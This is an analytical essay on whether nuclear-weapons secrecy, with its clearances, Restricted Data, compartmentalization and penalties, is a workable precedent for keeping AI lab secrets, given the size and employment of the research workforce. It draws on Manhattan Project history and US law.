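# How the Size and Employment of a Research Workforce Affect Secrecy in Nuclear Weapons and AI

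## The contrast and the terms it needs

Governments have tried to keep the design of nuclear weapons secret since the Second World War. Physicists made the first attempt on their own by withholding papers on nuclear fission. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of historian Alex Wellerstein's book on the subject, describes how this self-censorship gave way to formal secrecy in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, enforced strict compartmentalization, under which most workers knew only their own part.

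Research on artificial intelligence has been more open than research on nuclear weapons. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) listed nuclear security, biosecurity and cryptography as fields with more secrecy and caution than AI, whose researchers were then still arguing about what to hold back, if anything. Commercial rivalry has since led companies to hold back more. By 2025, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they were leaving more and more of their methods unpublished, and governments might need to restrict publication of the riskiest ones. Nuclear secrecy is the obvious precedent for such a restriction, but AI may differ in how many people know the secrets and whom those people work for.

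### A weapons designer and an AI researcher

If a designer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory calculates that a bomb would work with less plutonium than anyone had thought, the result is classified from the moment it exists, even if nobody has stamped it. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". The result belongs to a legal category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* definition covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material for energy.

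The designer may discuss the result only with colleagues who have the right clearance and need the result for their work. The government decides whether it may be published. *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, a section of the Atomic Energy Act, gave the former Atomic Energy Commission the task of determining which data "can be published without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Department of Energy now has that authority, and its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) describes the authority as government-wide. A designer who thinks the calculation harmless, or thinks the public ought to see it, still has no right to release it.

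Now suppose a researcher at an AI company discovers, while testing an unreleased model, that it can guide beginners through a step in making a pathogen where they used to fail. The researcher has signed a confidentiality agreement and so, whistleblower law aside, may not publish the finding without the company's permission. The company's executives decide whether to publish it in the model's safety documentation, report it to a government, or keep it secret, usually without needing a government official's approval beforehand.

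That freedom has limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who run or publish a study of AI assistance in weapons development may inadvertently violate national security laws, or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. The company has to work out for itself where those limits lie. A researcher who publishes against the company's wishes is likely to be fired and sued. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of confidential information.

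Congress could in principle put AI research into a category like Restricted Data. Mark and Scher (2025) examined that idea in *Governing AI R&D*, using the Atomic Energy Act as their model. They expect American courts to treat such a law as a prior restraint, which is a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume prior restraints to be unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

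### Clearance, classification and trade secrets

A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may have access to classified information. For the "Q" clearance, which covers Restricted Data up to Top Secret, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a full field investigation by the FBI, the Office of Personnel Management or another government agency.

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama issued in 2009 and the Information Security Oversight Office administers, sets the general American rules for access to classified information. In addition to a clearance, a person must have a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the specific information for an authorized government task. A government pamphlet hosted by The Black Vault makes each holder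 of classified information responsible for confirming a recipient's identity, clearance and need to know before sharing it.

Classification is the act of determining that information requires this protection. Officials choose among three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage they expect disclosure to do. Under the order, they can classify only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. This limit matters for AI because it normally excludes a finding that a company makes with its own money on its own computers. Restricted Data has no such condition, since its definition begins with "all information", and the order does not change the Atomic Energy Act. A researcher's employer or funder therefore largely determines whether officials can classify a result on most subjects, but makes no difference for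 bomb design.

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An owner's everyday precautions can look much like the government's. The law firm Fenwick's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* advises AI companies to write confidentiality agreements with duties that outlast employment, to limit employees' access to the code and data their role requires, and to demand sworn certifications from people who leave. But trade secret law has a different purpose, which is to protect the owner from theft and disloyal employees. It gives the owner no claim against a rival who independently discovers the same thing, and it does not stop the owner from publishing the secret.

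Whether information is classified or a trade secret is only a loose guide to how dangerous it is. The usual term for the danger comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. A company's price list can be a trade secret without being a hazard, and a recipe for a toxin in an old journal can be a hazard even though no official classified it and no company owns it.

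### What an AI company has to keep secret

Most of the secrets at issue belong to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These labs hold at least three kinds of secrets, which leak in different ways.

RAND, an American research organization, defines a model's weights as all the parameters that the model learns in training. These parameters are numbers stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file and has suitable hardware can run or adapt the model at once, without doing their own research. A large model has many billions of weights, too many for a person to memorize, so a thief has to move the file. The owner can confine the file to a few guarded servers and monitor what leaves them.

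Algorithmic insights are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), defines them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Insights like these add up quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

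Some insights are too large to steal in full without copying files. A custom training pipeline, for example, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Other insights can be explained in a few sentences, so a researcher can share them over lunch or at a conference, and will still know them after moving to another employer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

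Stolen weights and stolen insights are also useful in different ways. Weights are useful immediately, but they are only one model, which becomes outdated. An insight does little for someone without computing power, data and engineers, but someone who has all three can apply it to every model they build afterward.

Findings about dangerous capabilities, such as the AI researcher's pathogen result, are the remaining kind. The supporting material (transcripts, test questions, laboratory protocols) is kept in files, but the finding often fits in a sentence, and that sentence alone can be hazardous because it shows other people where to look. Code-breaking is a current example. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the National Security Agency, the American code-making and code-breaking agency, was considering a clearance requirement for sensitive AI work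 on cryptography and a right to see significant findings first.

Guarding weights and insights does not fully protect findings of this kind. If the model is sold to the public, any customer who asks the right questions may get the same result. Testing a model also means that someone at the company learns what it can do. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that evaluating a model for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks before its release could expose legally controlled information to whoever runs the evaluation.

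### The argument from the workforce

With these terms in place, the case against the nuclear precedent runs as follows.

1. Few people held nuclear secrets, and the state employed and cleared them.
2. Many people hold AI secrets. They move between jobs, and no state employs them.
3. As the holders of a secret multiply and disperse, enforcement weakens, and leaks and unilateral publication become likelier.
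4. Therefore nobody can keep AI secrets as states kept nuclear ones.

The claim about mobility in premise 2 concerns employers as well as people. Brundage remarks in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people move between AI companies "all the time, bringing secrets with them". When an AI researcher leaves for a competitor, only the former employer is entitled to enforce the old agreement, whereas a weapons designer who changes laboratories stays under the same government's rules.

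Premise 3 combines several effects. Enforcement is what an authority can do to holders who disclose the secret or are considering it. A leak is any disclosure that the authority over the secret did not permit, whatever the motive. Unilateral publication is one holder publishing while all the others hold back, and it need not break any rule. It is subject to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of an action to happen more often than is best when each of many well-meaning agents can take it alone.

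The conclusion leaves open whether some other arrangement could keep AI secrets, and for how long. It also assumes that there was a nuclear way of keeping secrets and that it worked well enough to be worth copying.

### Researchers, holders and parties free to publish

The argument depends on the words "few" and "many", which could refer to any of three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is the number of researchers in a field. The second, usually much smaller, is the number of holders of a particular secret, meaning the people and organizations that know it well enough to disclose it. The third, usually smaller still, is the number of parties free to publish, meaning those who can disclose the secret without anyone else's permission and without breaking a law or a contract.

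The size of a field, the number of human holders of a secret, and the number of parties free to publish it can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose 10,000 people work on training language models, and a team of 30 at one company finds a cheaper training method, which the company decides to keep secret. The secret has 30 human holders, but only the company is free to publish it. Any of the 30 could leak it, at the risk of losing their job and being sued. Then four university researchers, who need nobody's consent to publish, discover the same method. The number of human holders rises only from 30 to 34, but the number of parties free to publish rises from one to five, while the field stays the same size.

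If the original 30 worked in a weapons laboratory instead, there would again be only one party free to publish, the government. In this respect, a secret inside one company is like a nuclear secret. But the government is supposed to base its decision on the common defense and security, while the company may consider whatever it likes, including its share price.

The effects in premise 3 therefore depend on different numbers. Leakage should rise with the number of holders, since each is a possible source. Publication within the rules should rise with the number of parties free to publish. Enforcement depends on the number of holders and on how many employers and countries they are spread across. If a premise about AI is plausible because the whole field is large, it does not yet establish anything about the holders of one secret.

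The size of the field affects secrecy less directly, through rediscovery. The more people work on a problem, the sooner one of them is likely to find what somebody else is hiding, and the finder may not have signed a secrecy agreement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as part of an insight's "shelf life", which they put at weeks for some innovations and years for others. Nuclear secrets have a shelf life too. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with no clearance and little training in physics, worked out the design of the hydrogen bomb from encyclopedia articles and interviews with weapons scientists. His version was accurate enough, Wilson recounts, that the government went to court to stop a magazine from printing it.

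## How nuclear weapons secrecy was enforced on cleared workers

Howard Morland had no clearance for the government to take away, so the government had to go to court. It had more control over the weapons scientists he interviewed. They had passed an investigation, signed secrecy agreements and accepted limits on whom they could talk to about their work. An official who came to doubt them could bar them from that work. The argument from the workforce assumes that these controls worked because the state employed the people under them. Most of the controls date from the 1940s and still apply in some form, so this section begins with what a new employee encounters today.

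### From job offer to exit briefing

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, work for a private company that runs the lab under a government contract, but this makes little difference to their clearance. Under the security restrictions in the U.S. Code, a contractor must agree in writing to keep everyone away from Restricted Data until the government has investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty" and decided that their access will not endanger the common defense and security. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities* (2025), requires the same investigation for everyone at a weapons laboratory or plant who works in or around a place that holds Restricted Data, presumably including cleaners who never open a document.

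The engineer has to be an American citizen. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), an order covering federal and contractor staff, allows a rare exception for a foreigner with unusual skills that a mission urgently needs, if no qualified citizen is available. The foreigner may see only information that the United States would be willing to release to their own country. The order also bars Sandia from requesting clearances to build a reserve of cleared employees, or for classified work that nobody has yet specified.

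Clearances for Restricted Data come in two grades. An L clearance gives access to Restricted Data classified as Confidential, the lowest level, and to the less dangerous categories of plutonium and enriched uranium. A Q clearance gives access to Restricted Data at every level, and to these materials in the quantities and forms most useful for a bomb. The L grade dates from the 1950s, when the government wanted to share some of the less sensitive data with companies interested in nuclear power. An ordinary Top Secret clearance does not include a Q or an L.

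To get either one, the engineer fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers, and a trained federal employee, rather than Sandia, makes the decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016) requires officials to resolve any doubt about an applicant in favor of national security. They work from national guidelines covering thirteen kinds of concern, including allegiance, foreign influence, debt, drug use, criminal conduct and past mishandling of protected information. Large debts or a brother in Moscow can raise concern even if the applicant has done nothing wrong, because somebody could use them to pressure the applicant. Officials also consider how serious the problem was, how long ago it happened and how old the applicant was at the time. An applicant may refuse to answer a question, but the department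 may then stop processing the application.

The engineer then signs the Department of Energy's *DOE F 472.11* (2024), promising not to reveal Restricted Data learned through the job. The engineer must also sign a separate nondisclosure agreement, which covers classified information generally, before seeing any. After a security briefing, which the laboratory repeats every year, the engineer gets a badge that opens the gate.

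Under the need-to-know rule, a clearance alone does not give a worker access to classified files. An engineer with a Q clearance who works on fuzes, however senior, has no right to browse the design of the plutonium core.

Meanwhile, the department runs automated searches of government and commercial databases for as long as the engineer holds a clearance. If something turns up, it can ask for a credit report, a financial statement or a mental health evaluation. The engineer must report security-related events, such as their own foreign travel, and also report on colleagues who hold or are seeking clearances. Some positions require a polygraph examination. Refusing one is not a crime, but the engineer can lose the clearance for it.

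An engineer who wants to publish on a subject that may be classified must first submit the paper for classification review. Physicists devised an early form of this review themselves. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a theoretical physicist, set up a committee to read papers on nuclear fission before American journals printed them. Sensitive papers went only to a limited circle of researchers, as Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*. The committee intended to publish them eventually under their original dates, so that the authors would keep credit for their discoveries. This addressed one of scientists' strongest reasons for resisting secrecy, but the missing papers were noticeable. A Soviet physicist saw how few articles on the atomic nucleus had appeared in American journals in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

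The government could also seek changes to an article before it went on sale. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory in New Mexico. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

When the engineer resigns, they lose the clearance within days. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Termination Statement* (2026) provides for a final briefing, possibly by the engineer's manager, on the continuing duty to protect national security. The engineer then signs the Department of Energy's *DOE F 472.12 Security Termination* (2024), acknowledging the criminal penalties for disclosing Restricted Data "via any means". If the engineer refuses to sign, the office files the unsigned form with an explanation and still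 withdraws the clearance. The duty applies even without a signature, because the law also covers former employees. Someone who returns within two years can usually regain the clearance with fewer checks.

### Compartmentalization under Groves

The United States had almost no system of secrecy to build on when it began work on the bomb. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of essays on Wellerstein's history, describes its eventual system as improvised. Even compartmentalization, the rule most closely associated with General Groves, came from somebody else.

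In 1940 a group of senior scientists under Vannevar Bush, an engineer and science administrator, formed the National Defense Research Committee to help the armed forces develop weapons. They took an oath of allegiance, made their chief investigators sign secrecy pledges, and decided that people should receive only the classified information their task required. Quist thinks they did this to convince the military that professors could keep secrets. He points out that Groves, asked in 1954 about his earlier experience with security, said the Army had not really dealt with it before the bomb project. The committee's secretary later wrote that such rigid limits had been unnecessary, although they had probably made the armed forces more willing to share information early on.

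Groves enforced the rule far more widely. The project divided up the blueprints for its plants, had parts of the same equipment made in different places, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers to disguise their purpose.

He also put the work in places where he could control who came and went. Los Alamos designed the bombs, Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. All three sites were remote and fenced, and military police guarded them day and night. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* traces the creation of an isolated laboratory at Los Alamos to a fear that universities, which had done most of the fission research until then, were too likely to leak secrets.

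The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes how the Manhattan Project enforced secrecy on its workers. The FBI investigated them before they started, often for several weeks. Everyone, including construction workers, signed a pledge of silence. Badge colors showed how much a person could know. People who knew only their own task wore red or blue badges, and senior scientists who knew that the project was building an atomic bomb wore white ones. Censors at Los Alamos read incoming and outgoing mail. When Richard Feynman, a young theoretical physicist, sent his wife puzzles in code, security officials questioned him and asked him to stop. Nobody could travel from one site to another without Groves's permission.

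Security agents also followed people. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went by the name Nicholas Baker while on the project. According to a 1944 memo that Wellerstein reproduces, one of the agents watching Bohr kept him and his son from walking in front of a car.

Hiring was a way to control people who already knew too much. In February 1942 Bush learned that the Navy would not clear Arthur Compton, one of the main scientists working on fission, because of petitions Compton had signed. Bush overrode the refusal. He reasoned that newspapers and scientific journals were already speculating about the subject, so a scientist who might be a security risk could do less harm inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside it. If a bomb looked practical, he was inclined to take in "practically every physicist in the country" with knowledge of the subject. To reduce the number of people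 free to publish, that policy would have increased the number of people who held secrets, which the need-to-know rule is meant to limit.

Los Alamos was the main exception to compartmentalization. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia where scientists with white badges could hear about one another's problems, because he thought they would not solve the hard ones separately. In a June 1943 memo on sharing information, he sought a compromise between the free exchange that most of the scientists wanted and the strict separation that Groves demanded. Compartmentalization still applied outside the site, and elaborate protocols governed what Los Alamos could exchange with the project's laboratory in Chicago.

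Isolation made this openness less risky. Physicists who learned about the whole design at a colloquium lived in a guarded settlement, and censors read their letters. This did not prevent all spying. Klaus Fuchs, one of the physicists with access to those discussions, was passing information to the Soviet Union. Isolation also attracted attention. Oppenheimer told a Senate committee in 1945 that by 1944 every physicist in the country had a good idea of what Los Alamos was doing, because so much scientific talent had gathered in such a remote place.

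Groves kept people apart to keep them focused on their work as well as to keep secrets from the enemy. He testified in 1954 that if he had told his leading scientists about the whole project, they would have drifted from one interesting question to another and neglected their own jobs. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled that secrecy had also protected the project from interference. Wellerstein explains that members of Congress were a particular worry because they could cut off the project's money. In February 1945, Representative Albert Engel threatened to do so unless somebody told him what the money was for, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused to tell him.

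### What compartmentalization cost the research

The physicist Leo Szilard had campaigned since 1939 for scientists to withhold fission papers voluntarily, but he became one of the harshest critics of compartmentalization. In December 1945 he told senators that it suited military operations but damaged research. He said American scientists should have realized in the autumn of 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, to make bombs. Instead, they learned it in mid-1941 from British scientists, who were free to combine what they knew. Szilard thought that without this delay, the United States would most likely have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe.

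He probably overstated his case. Producing the uranium and plutonium was the hardest part of the project, according to Groves, and an earlier insight might not have brought the factories forward by as many months. But Quist, who does not object to classification itself, also thinks that two secretive officials probably delayed the American effort significantly. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, failed to circulate an early draft of the British report on the bomb, and Breit was reluctant to share research on fast neutrons.

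The clearest case is liquid thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium by holding a liquid uranium compound between a hot surface and a cold one. The Naval Research Laboratory had been developing it since before 1942. Groves knew by December 1942 that the Navy had a pilot plant running, yet the Manhattan Project did not take up the method until 1944. Ross Gunn, one of the Navy scientists, had asked the project for information and apparently received none. Szilard testified that Oppenheimer heard of the Navy's progress only because at least two scientists deliberately broke the rules, and that the project then officially requested the information its people already had. According to Szilard, an Army representative told senators that the plant the project later built at Oak Ridge had shortened the war by a week.

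Compartmentalization cannot be the whole explanation, because Groves, the one person it did not restrict, knew about the pilot plant and did not use it. The rule did prevent the scientists who recognized the value of the Navy's work from telling him so sooner.

Secrecy may also have endangered lives. Harold Urey, a chemist who led part of the enrichment research, testified about Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that carried out the final stage of enrichment. He said its staff learned that their uranium solutions could start an accidental chain reaction only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. Quist doubts that they came close to an accident. A colleague told him in 1988 that the plant's staff had known of the problem and designed their equipment accordingly, and that later measurements showed the original equipment was safe. Feynman gives a more alarming account in his memoirs.

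Scientists sometimes ignored the need-to-know rule. Szilard described visitors from other sites who came to his office and told him things they thought he ought to know. They did not mind if he revealed that he knew these things, as long as he did not tell the Army where he had heard them. The rule evidently depended on the cooperation of the people it restricted, even when they worked behind fences and their mail was censored. The visits show that Groves could not observe what one cleared scientist told another in a private office. They are not evidence that the visitors would have talked to outsiders, because the visitors were breaking the rule to speed up the bomb.

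### The Atomic Energy Acts and their penalties

Groves had relied on the Army's authority and on instructions from President Franklin Roosevelt. For peacetime, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which replaced the Army with a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the secrecy a permanent basis in law. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but nobody could find a workable line between the two. News of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada also broke early in 1946, and Congress worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was not strong enough. The final version created a category called Restricted Data, which covered nearly all information about atomic energy.

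Under the born secret doctrine, a weapons scientist could not excuse publishing a new idea by saying that officials had not yet classified it. The doctrine has an exception for new methods of separating isotopes, the step that turns natural uranium into bomb material. Most such methods become classified only when they show a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities, a stage Quist calls "adolescence", and researchers may work on them openly until then.

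The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the doctrine but relaxed some of the rules. Congress wanted private companies to build power reactors, and President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The 1946 act had let the commission release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security. The new test was whether publication posed an "undue risk", which left more room for judgment. From 1955, companies could also apply for permits to use Restricted Data for civilian work in their own business.

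The criminal penalties vary greatly with what the offender intended or had reason to expect. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets the most severe ones and applies to anyone who has the data, lawfully or not. A much lighter penalty, on the same pages of the Code as *Receipt of Restricted Data*, applies to people who have worked in or for the nuclear program, the armed forces or another government agency.

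| Disclosure | Who can commit the offense | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| With intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Anyone | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| With reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose | Anyone | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Knowingly, to a person without authorization | Present and former government employees, service members, contractors, licensees and their staff | A $12,500 fine |

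Before 1969 disclosure with intent to injure the country could carry the death penalty.

An employee who mentions a minor technical detail to a friend, with no reason to think it will go any further, therefore risks a fine under these provisions but no prison time. Someone who publishes a bomb design because they believe the public should see it risks a ten-year sentence, even if they wish the United States no harm, because a prosecutor could argue that they had reason to believe a foreign government would use the design.

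Carelessness alone is not an offense under any of these three provisions. An engineer who leaves a folder on a train, for example, has not knowingly communicated anything to anyone. Other laws still apply, including the Espionage Act, which punishes people who lose national defense information through gross negligence. Under the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), a contractor that breaks the rules for protecting Restricted Data may also have to pay a civil penalty, which gives it a financial reason to watch its staff. The engineer would probably worry most about losing their clearance.

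### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. He was perhaps the most famous physicist in the country after Albert Einstein, and still a consultant to the commission. Nichols, who had become the commission's general manager, sent him a letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned his ties to Communist friends, relatives and causes in the 1930s and 1940s, and officials had known about much of this when they cleared him. Another charge was that he had opposed developing the hydrogen bomb.

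Oppenheimer asked for a hearing, and a board of three men heard witnesses for about four weeks in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer had FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. The board concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission upheld that result four to one on June 29, a day before his consulting contract was due to run out.

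No prosecutor had charged Oppenheimer with a crime, no jury heard the evidence, and the security board did not have to find that he had disclosed anything. The decision to revoke his clearance ended his career as a government adviser, although he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research center in Princeton, until 1966. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, finding that the Atomic Energy Commission had violated its own rules.

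An ordinary weapons designer stood to lose more than Oppenheimer did, because few had a research institute to go back to and every American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons required the same clearance. Oppenheimer's case also shows how much the threat depended on whether the government could spare the person. The project let Compton in despite his petitions in 1942 and Oppenheimer in despite his associations in 1943 because it needed both men, but by 1954 the commission had plenty of other physicists.

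The current procedure gives the worker more protection, but it is still not a trial. Once a local security director recommends a suspension, a senior official has two working days to respond. If the official suspends the clearance, the worker loses access to classified material before any hearing, and the Department of Energy notifies the employer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the worker then receives a letter explaining the department's doubts in as much detail as national security permits, and has 20 days to request a hearing. The judge is a department lawyer. Workers may bring witnesses and a lawyer, at their own expense. Those who think the suspension is retaliation for whistleblowing can ask the department's inspector general to review it, but the case against them continues during the review.

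### The Soviet closed cities

The Soviet Union relied even more on physical isolation. In 1946 its government chose the town of Sarov, east of Moscow, for its first bomb design laboratory, removed the town from maps and later gave it the code name Arzamas-16. Similar towns grew up around the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. A fence enclosed each town, including the workers' families, and residents needed permission to leave or to receive visitors. In return they got better food and housing than most Soviet citizens. Los Alamos had similar restrictions during the war, but the Soviet government kept them in place for decades. It also ran nearly every other employer in the country and decided where people could live.

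Soviet scientists kept quiet partly because they worked behind fences and partly out of conviction. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues note that those who built the first Soviet bomb were loyal to the regime and determined not to lose the arms race. Historians are still far from a full account of how Soviet nuclear secrecy developed, according to the same source.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb at Sarov, was treated more harshly than Oppenheimer. In 1968, after his essay calling for intellectual freedom and nuclear disarmament appeared abroad, the authorities barred him from secret work. He went back to academic physics in Moscow, as Oppenheimer had gone back to Princeton. But in 1980, after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan, they banished him to the city of Gorky without a trial and kept him there for almost seven years.

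### What the state had to control

Vetting, need-to-know rules and continuous checks depended on the state's direct or indirect control of the job. An engineer at Sandia works for a company, which accepts the government's rules to get the contract. The statute imposes the same condition on companies that need a license for a nuclear reactor. A government can attach such terms to any work it pays for or licenses, but it needs another source of authority over a company that seeks neither its money nor a license.

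Censored mail, travel permits and the guarded openness of the Los Alamos colloquia depended on control of the site and, in the United States, on the war. In 1950 the Secretary of the Air Force asked Nichols about creating a similar organization to develop guided missiles, and Nichols answered that it was impossible to establish that degree of secrecy in peacetime. Officials stopped reading employees' letters home after the war but kept badges and locked areas, which private companies also use.

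Under the 1946 act, the government owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country, so a designer who left the program could remember everything and still have nothing to test it on. Government ownership also affected where discoveries were made. Quist points out that for many years most American information about atomic energy originated in the commission's own facilities, among people it had already cleared. By contrast, private companies developed much of the technology for conventional weapons in the hope of selling it, and officials had to classify it afterward. Although the born secret doctrine also covered ideas that private citizens came up with, in its early years it applied mostly to people who had already agreed to secrecy.

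The threat of losing a clearance was strongest for workers who could not lawfully use their skills anywhere else. Bomb designers in the United States could use their expertise only by working for the government or its contractors, and selling it to a foreign government could mean life in prison. An electrical engineer or programmer at a weapons laboratory had less to fear, since a civilian company might hire them the next month, perhaps for more money. Many of the specialists with the most to lose also knew the most sensitive secrets.

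Criminal law and the born secret doctrine required none of this, since they apply to anyone who has Restricted Data. Congress could try to write a similar law for another field without employing anyone in it, subject to the constitutional limits on prior restraint. Such a law might deter people from talking, but if it fails to deter someone, prosecution comes after the disclosure, when the secret may already be in print.

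## How many people held nuclear secrets, and who employed them

The first premise of the argument from the workforce is that few people held nuclear secrets, and that the state employed and cleared them. The Manhattan Project looks at first like a counterexample, because more than 100,000 people worked on it at its height, and private companies or universities employed nearly all of them.

### Half a million workers

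*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) draws on a once-secret Army report on the project's personnel, which has the most detailed figures. Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. Because of turnover, they had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of these hires came before the war ended, or roughly one for every 250 Americans. The number of individuals may be lower, because a carpenter who quit Hanford and later signed on at Oak Ridge would count twice. For the Soviet bomb project, Wellerstein has seen estimates of about 600,000 people.

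Construction crews at Hanford lost a fifth of their workers in an average month, and those at Oak Ridge lost 17 percent. Turnover was lower among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants, at 6.6 percent a month. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, more than half of any group would be gone within a year. Among Hanford's construction workers, resignations outnumbered dismissals three to one. Some workers quit because they were ill or had found other jobs, and others because they disliked the working conditions.

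The government tried to slow this movement. According to the official personnel history of the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, employers refused a "certificate of availability" to workers who left while the project still needed them. Without one, workers could not, at least technically, get another job for sixty days. The government also moved workers into the project. When it ran short of machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission made other employers release theirs, even when companies doing urgent war work protested.

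So the nuclear workforce was mobile too, despite controls that no AI company has. Most of those who left knew very little, which limited the damage to secrecy. A welder who quit Hanford after four months could tell people that a huge complex was being built in the desert, but probably not what it was for.

The government checked people's backgrounds despite the size of the workforce. The FBI handled so many military background investigations during the war that it turned a Washington sports arena into a filing center. By 1942 it was receiving 110,000 requests a month for "name checks". At that volume, many checks were presumably searches of card files rather than weeks of interviews with neighbors and former employers. According to Wellerstein, officials turned away a huge number of applicants for Hanford and Oak Ridge.

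### How many knew it was a bomb

In 1945 *Life* magazine estimated that at most a few dozen people in the country had known the full meaning of the Manhattan Project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* still cites these numbers, which are a journalist's guess. The first is almost certainly too low if "full meaning" means only that the project was building an atomic bomb. Scientists with white badges generally knew that, and Los Alamos alone had enough of them to hold a weekly colloquium.

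Many scientists elsewhere must have known or guessed. Wellerstein writes in the encyclopedia article *The Manhattan Project* that thousands of academic scientists took part and that the project had several hundred sites, including more than two dozen universities. Some of these universities had been studying fission before the Army took over. *Life*'s figure of a few dozen is more believable as a count of people who understood how the bomb designs, the factories and the military plans fitted together. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History credits only Groves with knowledge of the entire project.

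The size of Los Alamos gives some idea of the upper limit on how many people held nuclear secrets. Its planners expected no more than 300 people. It grew well beyond that, but Wellerstein puts the contractor staff there and at related sites at a couple of thousand at most, less than 2 percent of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. That figure excludes the soldiers with technical training who worked alongside them, but it includes nurses, who had no need to know how a bomb worked.

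Including senior scientists and officials at other sites, probably between several hundred and 5,000 people had been told the project's purpose. Even 5,000 would be only about 1 percent of everyone the project hired. Fewer still knew the design well enough to explain it.

### Universities and companies as employers

The University of California ran Los Alamos, and the title page of the laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), lists the number of the university's government contract. The chemical company DuPont built and operated Hanford. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee Eastman ran Y-12, and a subsidiary of Union Carbide ran K-25, a uranium enrichment plant. The project had about 1,800 military personnel when its total workforce peaked, and 5,600 a year later.

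Under a typical industrial contract, the government reimbursed the company's costs and added a fixed fee. The company hired people on roughly its usual terms, but the War Department had to approve its pay scales, and Groves and the Under Secretary of War had to authorize any salary above $9,000 a year. University scientists probably received the largest raises on the project, partly to compensate for the academic privileges they had given up. Many asked for more than the Army thought justified. The Manhattan District admitted that it paid them anyway because the project could not succeed without them.

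Secrecy limited the rights that workers with less bargaining power had against their private employers. American labor law let employees petition for an election to choose a union, but the process involved public hearings, which might have revealed classified information. The first petition at Oak Ridge came in the fall of 1943. Army officials persuaded unions to withdraw such petitions, or persuaded the National Labor Relations Board to set them aside. Oak Ridge did not open to union organizing until 1946, and even then the Army told the unions that security ruled out organizing at other installations. District officials also attended union meetings at Oak Ridge and reviewed the unions' correspondence.

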